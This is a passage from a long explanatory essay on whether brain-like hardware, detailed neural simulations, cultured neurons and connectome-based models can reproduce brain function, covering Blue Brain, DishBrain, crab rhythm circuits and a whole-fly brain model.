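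This would spare programmers much tedious work, but like von Neumann's conclusion about idealised neurons, it helps only people who can specify the function they want. Abreu and Pedersen (2024), in *Neuromorphic Programming*, argue that the value of these machines depends on whether people can program them for relevant tasks, and that current programming methods often come from deep learning.

Giacomo Indiveri, one of the field's pioneers, remarked in 2021 that the word "neuromorphic" had drifted from Mead's meaning. In 2025 he published an essay in the journal *Neuron* titled "Neuromorphic is dead. Long live neuromorphic". *Neuromorphic to me* (2025), a response by the computational neuroscientist Alexander James White, complains that the label has become a fuzzy marketing term. People judge the same hardware by its energy use, its resemblance to biology or its ability to compete with ChatGPT,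 and a chip can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

The lack of a theory may matter less than Jaeger suggests. Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, recalls that the first issue of the journal *Neural Computation*, in 1989, contained papers on training networks on general-purpose computers and on building special chips to process sensory signals. The first approach came to dominate the industry. The turning point was in 2012, when a network trained on graphics processors won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Mead says the winners combined sound reasoning with trying a great many variations. They relied on digital theory to make the processors work, but let a training procedure find the network's connections.

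### Why better neurons do not bring a learning rule

Al Mubasher and Awad conclude that neuromorphic hardware cannot by itself supply a learning rule that works at scale. Learning requires working out how much each connection contributed to an error, a problem called credit assignment. Mainstream AI uses backpropagation, which sends error signals backwards through the network. This suits graphics processors well because they are built for large, synchronised multiplications. Neuromorphic chips are better suited to scattered spikes and to changes that depend only on activity at one synapse, and no known local rule of this kind matches backpropagation in large, deep networks.

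Several chips, including Loihi, can learn as they run, but they rely on local rules. *BrainFreeze*, in its comparison of large systems, lists Neurogrid and IBM's TrueNorth among the chips that cannot change their synapses during operation.

The review compares two networks of identical integrate-and-fire neurons. Engineers train one with a smoothed version of backpropagation, because a spike is all-or-nothing and gives no gradual error to follow. The other strengthens or weakens each synapse according to the timing of the spikes on either side of it. The neurons are equally faithful to biology in both networks, but only the first method has produced large networks that perform well. Making the neurons realistic therefore does not ensure that a network learns the way the brain does, or that it learns well.

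Hardware may still influence which learning rules people discover. Al Mubasher and Awad draw on Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds partly because it suits the machines available for testing it. Local rules have been tested against other methods on processors designed for something else. Researchers might find a good one if they could easily test candidates on large neuromorphic systems. Mead sketches an analogue chip that could run backpropagation, with the same transistors carrying signals forwards and errors backwards, though people would still have to supply the rule. He calls the idea quite speculative and says it would take major inventions.

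According to the review, a strictly local learning rule would count against the conclusion about scale if it matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet image collection, or in a GPT-class language model, with comparable computing power.

### Whether the material is part of the function

In *The hardware is the software*, Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023) argue that a brain's procedures can't be separated from its hardware, whereas the hardware discussed so far has looked like a faster or more efficient way to run an arrangement that came from elsewhere. They imagine intelligent aliens whose ancestors evolved the ability to send and detect laser light. Communication in the human cortex uses about 35 times as much energy as computation. Creatures that could send signals over long distances with little energy would face different limits, so their brains would probably work by different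 methods. On this view, nobody could have designed the brain's procedures first and chosen the material afterwards.

The AI methods that came to dominate consist largely of matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very well. This is some evidence that hardware influences which methods succeed. But Laydevant and colleagues argue that copying biology on a substrate with different physics may lose whatever made the original efficient. Forcing a device to behave like an idealised neuron can require complicated circuits and tight control, which cancel out the efficiency gains. The silicon retina worked well because transistors naturally produce a logarithmic response. Rather than have engineers make more faithful neurons, Laydevant and colleagues would like neuroscientists to look for principles of intelligence that hold on any hardware.

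The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta makes a stronger case for biological material in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026). Chirimuuta asks what could run on other materials in practice, rather than in principle. A system's abilities are "practically medium independent" if some formal description of the system accounts for all its known functional capacities and people can implement that description in a fundamentally different material with realistic resources.

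An ordinary laptop passes this test, but Chirimuuta thinks a brain fails it because no description of a brain meets both conditions. A digital machine can run a network of simple units, but such a network leaves out the chemistry, including most of what governs how synapses change. A description of every relevant molecule might account for everything a brain can do, but no digital machine could run it on the scale of a brain.

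Chirimuuta expects the chemistry to matter mainly because using it saves energy. Suppose someone signals with one arm. If the arm can only be up or down, each position conveys one bit, but if an observer can tell 16 angles apart, each conveys four. The second code conveys more by using the way arms move, which also makes it harder to transfer to a lamp or a flag. Digital computers are designed to ignore nearly all the properties of their material, and they use energy, on cooling for instance, to stop those properties interfering. Brains evolved under tight limits on energy. Most of their signalling uses local chemical reactions, which take little energy, and spikes, which take more, are reserved for fast messages over longer distances. Chirimuuta argues that brains could not have evolved under these limits if they had left as much of their material's capacity unused as computers do. A brain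 runs on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about 2 megawatts, though the cluster may be doing work for thousands of people.

The argument makes it likely that brains use a lot of their chemistry, but it does not show that another material couldn't do the same jobs by other means. Chirimuuta also acknowledges that how much chemistry a model needs is an open question in neuroscience. She cites work by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues in which an extremely simplified model of a patch of visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. The second condition is also very demanding, because a machine that lacked some of the brain's capacities would fail it even if it could do most of what anyone would want it to do. Chirimuuta allows that digital networks may already have an "alien" form of intelligence, but she concludes that human-like general intelligence, which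 for her includes consciousness and understanding, is not feasible on digital hardware.

If she is right, a brain-like substrate is necessary for the full range of a brain's abilities with realistic resources. Neither she nor Laydevant and colleagues argue that it is sufficient. Existing chips are evidence against sufficiency, since the same artificial neurons do quite different things depending on what people load into them. Someone could object that these chips imitate only spikes and that living material might be different. But if the chemistry does matter, each of the engineer's perfect neurons must also have chemical sensors, and the engineer has to find the right settings for those as well as for the synapses.

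The claim of necessity, at least, can be assessed by calculation. Chirimuuta suggests estimating how much computing it would take to simulate both the chemical and the electrical signalling in a single neural circuit. The estimate could show whether the obstacle is today's energy supply, which might grow, or an energy demand that no conceivable supply could meet.

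## Detailed simulations and living neurons in a dish

A simulated neuron can be more detailed than one on a chip, because a programmer can add another chemical process without redesigning a circuit. Living cultures use real neurons. Researchers can now work with either kind in large numbers, but neither comes with the exact wiring of a particular brain.

### Building a piece of rat cortex

The neuroscientist Henry Markram led the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, from 2005 to 2024. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015), his team described a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, from the area that receives touch signals from the hind limb. The model has about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team measured samples of cells and used rules to fill in the rest, rather than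 tracing the wiring of a real block of tissue.

The team recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain, and 2,052 of these took up enough stain to classify by shape. They sorted these into 55 types by layer and branching pattern, traced about 1,000 of them in three dimensions, and made extra copies of the tracings with slightly different branch angles and lengths. Electrical tests on more than 3,900 neurons revealed 11 firing patterns, including steady, stuttering and irregular ones. Combining shape and firing pattern gave 207 types of neuron.

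Each model neuron also needed ion channels, the pores in the membrane that produce a spike by opening and closing. The team placed up to 13 kinds along the branches of each cell. An algorithm then searched for the channel densities that best reproduced the height, width and frequency of a real cell's spikes. The team tested the resulting models with stimuli they had not used in the search, and kept about 40 per cent of them.

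To wire the cells together, a program placed them in a virtual block and found every point where one cell's axon came close enough to another's dendrite to form a synapse. There were about 638 million such points, about 17 times the final number of synapses. The program removed points at random, then removed connections with too few contacts, then thinned out the rest until the statistics matched those of real tissue. Each run therefore produced different wiring with similar statistics. Nobody had measured synapse strength for most of the model's 1,941 kinds of connection, so the team used an average for a broader class.

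### Realistic activity without a task

The simulated tissue produced slow bursts of activity about once a second when it had as much calcium as experimenters normally use in slices. When the team lowered the calcium to roughly the level in a living brain, which makes synapses release less neurotransmitter, the bursts gave way to irregular, unsynchronised firing. They then found the same change in real slices. The model also reproduced several findings from living animals without further adjustment. A simulated touch to a single whisker set off most responses within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells generally fired first. However, fewer cells reduced their firing after the touch than in the animals.

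Markram and colleagues built 42 versions of the circuit, each with its own random wiring, and all of them showed the same range from synchronised to unsynchronised firing. This is reassuring for anyone who studies such rhythms, because the result does not depend on one particular wiring. But because so many different wirings produce the rhythms, they are poor evidence that a circuit could do anything useful, and they cannot show that any of the circuits has the arrangement a rat uses to feel its foot.

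The experiment closest to a task tested whether single neurons responded differently to inputs at two nearby places. Many did when the inputs were 150 micrometres apart, and a few did at 50. The researchers detected the difference with a statistical test, but nothing in the model used it to make a decision. The random wiring did matter here, because where in the circuit neurons distinguished the inputs well or badly varied from version to version.

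The model performed no task, and it could not have learned one, because it left out plasticity, the lasting change of synapses with experience. It also left out glia, neuromodulators and most of the block's normal input. Markram and colleagues estimate that neurons inside the block form only about 20 per cent of the synapses there, and fibres from elsewhere form the rest. The model is therefore strong evidence that detailed neurons and realistic statistics can produce realistic activity, but weak evidence about what cortex can do, because it had no senses, muscles or way to learn.

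### What Markram promised and what the project delivered

Markram's ambitions had been much larger. In July 2009 he told a TED audience in Oxford that he could simulate a human brain within ten years, and that it would appear as a hologram and talk to them. In 2013 the European Commission awarded his related Human Brain Project 1 billion euros. According to *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), almost 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter against the project in 2014, and it later turned to collecting data and building software. The project ended in 2023. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* puts its spending at about 600 million euros.

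By 2019 Markram was saying that he had never intended the simulation to do much of anything, and that he wanted a test bed for scientists' hypotheses. This is hard to reconcile with the talking hologram, or with his statement to IEEE Spectrum, for *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), that Blue Brain would search the internet by itself and try to become more real, "like a Pinocchio".

Blue Brain declared its mission accomplished when it closed in 2024. By then the mission was to overcome most of the obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically. The project's *Press Resources* page lists 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses modelled, about the size of a whole mouse brain. Some regions are modelled in detail and others are simplified. *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* explains that the project's tissue models represent average mouse tissue and are not exact copies of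 any one brain.

The project made progress from its 2015 model, which covered a fraction of a per cent of a rat's brain. But it changed both the species and the standard of success. The missed deadline does not show that a detailed human simulation could not talk, because nobody at Blue Brain built one. Markram blamed political resistance for much of the delay. The smaller models the project finished are better evidence, and their builders reported activity rather than abilities.

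### IBM's "cat-scale" simulation

In November 2009, four months after Markram's talk, researchers from IBM and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced a simulation with 1 billion spiking neurons and 10 trillion synapses. Vu (2009), in *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*, reports that it exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex and ran in nearly real time. The computer had 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory, which is only about 14 bytes per synapse, enough for three or four ordinary numbers. The simulated synapses could learn, unlike those in the 2015 rat model.

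Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer to call the work a hoax. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* quotes him saying that it was "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity". Dharmendra Modha, who led the IBM team, was already correcting journalists who wrote that he had built a cat brain, and insisted on the term "cat-scale". The team had won its prize for high-performance computing and wanted to build low-power chips that borrowed ideas from the brain. Judged by those aims, the simulation was a success.

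Markram was right that matching a cat's cell count does not make a cat's brain, but more complex neurons would not have closed the gap either. His own team later modeled neurons in far more detail than IBM had, and still had no account of how to arrange them to perform a task. The neuroscientist Jim Olds told IEEE Spectrum that Markram took the neuron to be the brain's basic unit, but that without a theory of cognition nobody could rule out a smaller essential unit, such as the ion channel. It is hard to decide when a simulation's parts are faithful enough without knowing what they are for.

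### A whole mouse cortex and a human-sized network

In November 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions presented a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It had much of Blue Brain's detail and far more cells. It modeled each neuron as a tree of several hundred compartments, each with its own voltage. The simulation ran on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, and took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire (2025) that simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower than real time.

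The team published a video of the cortex at rest. The Allen Institute says researchers could use the model for virtual experiments on how Alzheimer's disease damages neural networks, how seizures spread and how brain waves affect attention. The model lacks plasticity, the effects of neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. Arkhipov cautioned GeekWire that the simulation shows only what is technically feasible, and that making such models biologically realistic would take far more experimental data.

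Ten months later, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, reported a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, matching common estimates for a human brain. It ran on 11.2 million processor cores of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. They intend the simulation for studying brain disorders and testing possible treatments.

Simulations now have enough neurons, but they lack data on how individual neurons connect. Feng and colleagues derived their network's structure from magnetic resonance scans, in which each point covers thousands of neurons, so a program has to fill in the connections between individual cells. It can save memory by recomputing a synapse whenever the simulation needs it instead of storing it, but only because a fixed procedure determines the synapses. The 100 trillion connections therefore contain little information beyond the scans, the procedure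 and its settings. A person's synapses also depend on what that person has learned, which no general procedure could regenerate.

### Simulations as instruments

Defenders of large brain simulations say that critics are wrong to judge them by whether they have the brain's abilities. *The scientific case for brain simulations* (2019), by Einevoll, Destexhe and other scientists from the Human Brain Project, argues that simulations "will likely be indispensable for bridging the scales" between single neurons and whole systems. It compares them to weather forecasts, which use local physics and chemistry to predict rain and wind across the globe.

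Adrienne Fairhall, a neuroscientist with a background in physics, rejected the comparison with weather. She said that weather is not about anything else, whereas a brain takes in information about the world and moves a body that changes it. A model without eyes or limbs could get the physics of the tissue right and still not reveal what the tissue is for. Grace Lindsay, who was writing a book on brain models, thought the plan was circular, because scientists would need much of the knowledge they hoped to get from an accurate simulation in order to build it.

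The 2015 model is a partial answer to Lindsay, because it was useful even if it cannot do anything a rat does. Though incomplete, it predicted the effect of lowering calcium before the team confirmed this in real slices. It also revealed an error in the data. Earlier studies had reported between 40,000 and 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the number of synapses, and when the team recounted, they found nearly 109,000.

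The case for very large simulations is weaker. Anne Churchland, who models how brains combine sight and sound, said she could do so with hundreds of thousands of neurons and did not see what 70 billion would add. Markram and colleagues tested circuits of different sizes and found that the range of activity stopped changing in kind at about the size of their original block, even when they made the circuit more than three times as large. A bigger model is apparently unnecessary for studying local rhythms, though it is needed to study how a seizure crosses the brain.

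If detailed simulations are research instruments, their lack of abilities is not a failure. But anyone who defends them this way can no longer claim that abilities will appear once the parts are good enough. Spaun, a model with only 2.5 million simplified neurons, can do simple arithmetic because its designers arranged the neurons for that purpose.

### Real neurons in a dish

These simulations may lack abilities because their neurons leave out something important. Living neurons don't have this problem, since they contain every ion channel and chemical pathway, including ones that nobody has discovered, and their synapses change with experience. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single dendrite can compute something close to the "exclusive or" that took three threshold units. One input sets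 off a local spike in the dendrite, but several at once can shut down the channels and prevent the spike.

Biologists have grown neurons outside the body for more than a century, and since the 1970s have been able to record from cultures with grids of electrodes. They can now grow human neurons from stem cells, either as a flat layer or as an organoid, a small three-dimensional piece of tissue that partly organises itself. The cells connect to one another without instructions, but not in the pattern of any brain. Patel and colleagues, some of whom work for the Australian company Cortical Labs, list what a living network needs to learn well, including a mixture of cell types and an organisation into modules and hierarchies, which engineered tissue does not fully reproduce. So even people who build such systems do not expect the cells alone to be enough.

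The best-known experiment is DishBrain, which Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs published in 2022. They grew about 800,000 human or mouse cortical cells on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes delivered pulses whose location and rate indicated where the ball was. A computer counted spikes in other parts of the culture and moved the paddle up or down depending on which part was more active.

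Nothing in the game itself rewarded the culture for hitting the ball, so the team had to devise feedback. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a short, predictable burst of stimulation. After a miss, they received several seconds of random stimulation. The team based this feedback on Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that living systems act to make their input more predictable. If the principle applies to a culture, the cells should change their activity to avoid the random pulses.

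The researchers compared the first five minutes of each session with the next fifteen. Cultures with the full feedback kept the ball in play for longer in the second period. Control cultures did not show the same learning when silence replaced the feedback or when the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued. This is good evidence that the structure of the feedback mattered, since the controls also contained living neurons. But the improvement was small, and the cultures still missed often, so rallies remained short.

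The claim in the paper's title that the neurons "exhibit sentience" drew more criticism than the data did. In 2023 Fuat Balcı and about thirty other scientists argued in a reply, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, that the results did not justify such words. Kagan and colleagues had defined sentience as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which is much weaker than the usual meaning, the capacity to feel. The reply does not refute the measured improvement, but it is a good reason not to read the experiment as evidence of a mind.

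### How much of the result comes from the cells

The experimenters had done much of the work before the neurons played. They reduced the game to a few signals, decided which activity would count as "up" and which as "down", and decided what would follow a hit or a miss. Suppose, as a simplification, that a player only has to link each of the eight input electrodes to one of the two movements. There are then 2^8, or 256, possible ways to play, and a player that found the right one would have learned eight bits, a tiny fraction of the information needed to specify the connections among 800,000 cells.

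The cells' own plasticity presumably produced the improvement, so they contributed something that a chip without a learning rule could not. A later comparison by members of the same group supports this. They gave three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards, about as much playing time as the cultures had. The cultures improved faster, but such algorithms are known to need a lot of practice. The result is about how quickly neurons learn from little experience, and doesn't show that they play Pong well. A programmer could beat both the cultures and the algorithms with a single line of code that moves the paddle towards the ball.

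In other experiments a conventional computer does more of the learning. Feng Guo's group at Indiana University reported in 2023 that a human brain organoid could help recognise speakers. The researchers converted recordings of Japanese vowels into patterns of electrical pulses, recorded the organoid's response, and trained a simple program to identify from that response which of eight people had spoken. After training, the system was right about 78 per cent of the time. The organoid's complicated response made the voices easier to separate. The tissue also did more than pass on its input, since accuracy no longer improved with training when the group used a drug to block plasticity.

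A more demanding test is to balance a pole on a cart by moving the cart left and right. This is a standard exercise in control engineering, because the pole falls without constant correction. In *Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids*, first released in December 2024, Ash Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, connected organoids of mouse cortex to a simulated cart. Electrical pulses carried information about the pole to the tissue, and the tissue's spikes moved the cart. The researchers also applied bursts of high-frequency stimulation as a training signal, and varied how they chose which neurons to stimulate.

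Most of the organoids balanced the pole better when a reinforcement learning algorithm chose which neurons to stimulate than when the choice was random or there was no training signal. The random condition rules out extra stimulation alone as the explanation. The neurons must have changed in a useful direction, which they could do because they are alive. But the tissue was the same kind in all three conditions, and the large difference came from the algorithm, which ran on an ordinary computer, tracked how well the pole stayed up, and learned which neurons to stimulate next.

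## What a wiring diagram adds

A connectome records the wiring of a real brain, which the neurons in a dish lacked. To make one, researchers stain a nervous system with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each fibre from picture to picture. Software does much of the tracing, but people still spent 33 person-years correcting the first complete map of a fly's brain, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026).

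Researchers can often predict from the images which neurotransmitter a cell releases, and from that whether it excites or inhibits its targets. The map still doesn't specify the parameters, so anyone building a working model from it has to measure them, guess them or find them by training.

### The worm's map and the worm's signals

In 1986, *C. elegans* became the first animal with a nearly complete wiring diagram. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* points out that this diagram had a major gap in the nerve cord, and that earlier attempts to fill it had assumed, without justification, that a few traced neurons were typical of the others. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten datasets on the worm's wiring. Because the worm has few neurons and has been studied for many years, it is a good animal for testing whether wiring predicts how signals travel.

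Randi, Sharma and colleagues carried out this test in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms in which a focused laser pulse activates a single neuron and active neurons glow more brightly. In 113 worms, they activated head neurons one at a time and watched the rest. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

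Pairs joined by a synapse were more likely to show a response than pairs without one, but many directly connected pairs reliably showed none. Since signals can also take indirect routes, the team used the map's synapse counts to build a simulation that predicted the response of every pair. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but across all pairs, the simulation predicted response size less accurately than always using the average would have.

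Wrong parameters could explain such a failure, so the researchers let a computer choose the best strength and sign for every connection on the map without adding new connections. The match improved but was still poor, which suggested that some signals travel by routes not on the map.

They found such routes in neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release and that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that, according to the map, should not have responded. All three have receptors for RID's peptides. In mutant worms that cannot release such chemicals normally, the responses shrank or disappeared. The team identified 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, some in less than a second.

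The experiment used immobilised worms whose added genes made them much less active than normal worms. The simulation's assumptions about timing may also be wrong. Drifting peptides probably work best in a tiny animal, so the problem may be smaller in larger brains. Even so, the measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

A wiring diagram is more useful to someone who already knows which behaviour to explain. To model how the worm steers towards salt, Izquierdo and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, searched the connectome for paths from the cells that sense chemicals to the neurons that move the neck, then simplified the resulting network as far as they could. They ended up with an ensemble of models because the wiring and the behaviour together did not determine a single set of parameters.

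### The crab's stomach

The best-studied case of this ambiguity is the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that produces the rhythms of a crab's stomach. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis* explains that the faster one, the pyloric rhythm, has a pacemaker of three neurons that fire in bursts together. They inhibit two other kinds of neuron, which therefore fire between the pacemaker's bursts.

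Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simplified this circuit to three model cells and simulated more than 20 million versions with different synapse strengths and cell properties. Widely different combinations produced nearly indistinguishable rhythms. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* later used a statistical method to search a version with 31 parameters and also found that very different settings gave similar activity.

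The integrate-and-fire equation shows how this can happen. A neuron with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, an input of 30 millivolts and a threshold of 20 millivolts fires about 90 times a second. A second neuron with the same time constant but twice the input and threshold fires at exactly the same moments, because every voltage in the equation doubles. Neither a wiring map nor a recording of the spikes could distinguish the two neurons. But if both inputs drop by 15 millivolts, the first neuron stops firing because its input is now 15 millivolts, below its threshold of 20. The second neuron's input is now 45 millivolts, still above its threshold of 40, so it keeps firing about 45 times a second.

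A copy of a particular crab's circuit, built from its wiring and a recording of its normal activity, might stop behaving correctly when conditions change.

In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to examine whether real circuits vary as much as Prinz and colleagues had concluded. The challenge is reasonable, because a setting that works in a simulation may never occur in an animal. But it does not affect the narrower point that the wiring and the rhythm do not determine the parameters.

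Some of the parameters that matter most may belong to the cells rather than to the connections between them. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) took 100 versions of the circuit with similar rhythms but widely different parameters, and varied those parameters. The rhythm was more robust to changes in synapse strength than to changes in the cells' ion channels, and a connectome does not record those channels.

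### One circuit, several functions

Neuromodulators can change these properties while the animal is alive by altering how easily a cell's ion channels open or how strongly its synapses act. A neuron that fired only in response to input may then start to fire in bursts by itself, or a weak connection may become strong enough to affect the circuit's activity.

The crab's ganglion also produces a slower rhythm, the gastric mill rhythm. *Interrogating theoretical models of neural computation with emergent property inference* describes a model of five neurons, with two in the fast rhythm, two in the slow one and a fifth that receives inhibition from both groups. The fifth neuron can join either rhythm, depending on the modulators present. It can also fire at a frequency between the two, and the researchers looked for settings that produce this by varying only the strength of the electrical coupling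 between cells and the strength of one set of synapses.

The wiring is the same in every case. A perfect connectome of this circuit would show that both groups inhibit the fifth neuron, but not which group it was working with when the animal died. Randi and colleagues describe modulation and learning as ways to select from "a menu of possible latent circuits". To tell which circuit is in use, a modeller would also need to know which chemicals are present and which receptors each cell has.

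### A fly brain with one adjustable number

After the worm and the crab, one might expect little from a model that uses only wiring. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built one for the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. Every neuron is an integrate-and-fire unit with identical settings, which the team took from earlier studies. The voltage v and the input g of each neuron follow

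τ dv/dt = V_rest − v + g

τ_s dg/dt = −g

where τ is 20 milliseconds and τ_s, which determines how fast the input fades, is 5. When a neuron with n synapses onto another one fires, the other's g changes by 0.275n millivolts, upwards for an excitatory neuron and downwards for an inhibitory one. The value 0.275 is the model's only free parameter. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest. Solving the equations for a single volley of input gives a peak voltage of 0.275n × (1/4)^(4/3), or about 0.043n millivolts, so about 162 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

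The team first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired. This alone was not much of a prediction, because Shiu and colleagues had chosen the free parameter to make MN9 fire, as Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) note in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. But when the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 simulations.

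The model did well on neurons that had not been used to set that number. Earlier experiments had found ten types of cell that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight could activate MN9. The team then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 of them would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It had predicted no effect for the other 95, but 4 of them had one. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, while predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 92.

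More impressively, the model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would inhibit feeding, although other researchers had linked them to an attraction to low concentrations of salt. It also predicted that these neurons would not override a strong taste of sugar, whereas neurons that sense bitterness would. Experiments with flies confirmed both predictions. The team also silenced six types of neuron in real flies that the model needed for its response to water. In five cases, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis.

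The second test was of grooming, which a fly does when something disturbs its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a cell that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group activated the cell strongly, although one would expect both to do so from the synapse counts alone. Recordings from flies confirmed the model's result. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that act on the same cell, which may explain its weaker effect, but nobody had yet tested that explanation in a fly.

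Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent without the screen of 106 cell types. Several of the failures have identifiable causes. A neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in the fly but not in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, and probably triggers feeding by releasing the cells that this neuron holds back. The model's neurons are silent until something activates them, so Phantom has nothing to release. Another cell, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

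These results conflict less with the worm's than they first appear to. Shiu and colleagues mostly predicted whether a neuron would respond or have an effect, in two circuits with well-known inputs and outputs. Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses among most of the neurons in the worm's head. Wiring can be a good guide to which neurons respond or have an effect in well-known circuits, even if it is a poor guide to the sizes of responses across most of the head.

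The fly model also strengthens the case that how neurons are wired together matters more than how realistic each one is. The Blue Brain model had realistic neurons and statistically plausible wiring, but it performed no task. The fly model used far cruder neurons with wiring from a real animal, and it reproduced how particular tastes lead to a particular movement.

### Finding the missing parameters

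A modeller can try to find the missing parameters by training. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues did so for the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They built a network from the measured connections among 64 cell types, left 734 parameters free, and trained it to detect motion in video. Although they used no recordings of neurons in training, the network's activity matched the findings of 26 experimental studies, including which cells respond to movement in which direction.

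This is strong evidence that wiring and a task can together reveal what individual neurons do. But the researchers had the advantage of already knowing what the circuit was for, which is where Marr wanted neuroscientists to begin. The fly's visual system also repeats the same small circuit for each point in its view, so one set of numbers for each cell type can describe thousands of neurons. Much of a brain has neither a known task nor such a regular structure.

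Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) used pairs of artificial networks to study how many recordings a modeller would need as well as a wiring diagram. A "teacher" network stood for the brain, and a "student" network with the same connections, but without the teacher's cell properties, was trained to reproduce its activity. With only the wiring to constrain it, the student could often behave quite differently from the teacher. When the student was also trained on the activity of a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it could predict the activity of the rest. A student without the teacher's connections could not do this, even when it matched the recorded neurons.

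A connectome may greatly reduce the number of recordings a modeller needs, even when it predicts little by itself. This result comes from model networks in which the student model is given the exact wiring, whereas real maps have errors and missing connections. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) propose measuring directly how strongly the fly's neurons affect one another, and using the connectome to make the measurements more efficient.

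### The digital sphinx

Training can also produce convincing behaviour that depends little on the wiring. In early 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and released a video of the model controlling a simulated fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon combined a fly brain connectome, part of a model of the fly's visual system and a simulated body called NeuroMechFly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, other researchers had based the body on X-ray scans and given it 65 segments.

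Accounts differ on how Eon connected the brain to the body. The Transmitter reports that the company trained the connection with reinforcement learning, while *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) describes a few neurons chosen by hand. Eon had not published the details, so Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said it was unclear whether its model was any more accurate than a random network. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and now heads engineering at Eon, accepted that the simulated fly was "not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

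Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington answered it with a deliberately absurd model, which they described in *The digital sphinx*. They put the nervous system of a worm, which has no legs, in charge of a fly's body. The model repeats the following steps:

1. The simulated fly body sends sensory signals to a model of the worm's nervous system.
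2. The signals spread through the worm's 302 neurons along the connections on its map. The connections and the assumed properties of the cells never change.
3. An artificial network reads the activity of the worm's motor neurons and converts it into commands for the fly's leg muscles.
4. A physics simulator calculates how the body moves, which produces new sensory signals.

Reinforcement learning rewarded the system when its movements resembled those of real flies, and adjusted the artificial network accordingly. After enough training, the fly walked realistically.

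The worm's connectome presumably helped by providing a rich mixture of changing signals. Suppose a trained program has to produce one number at each of 300 successive moments, and can use any weighted sum of 300 neurons' activity. If no neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the others', some set of weights will produce any 300 numbers exactly. The sphinx's trained network is more complicated and has to respond to a moving body, but it could use the worm's neurons in a similar way. In the experiment that used a brain organoid to recognise speakers, researchers also trained a program to read the activity of a network that nobody had arranged for the task.

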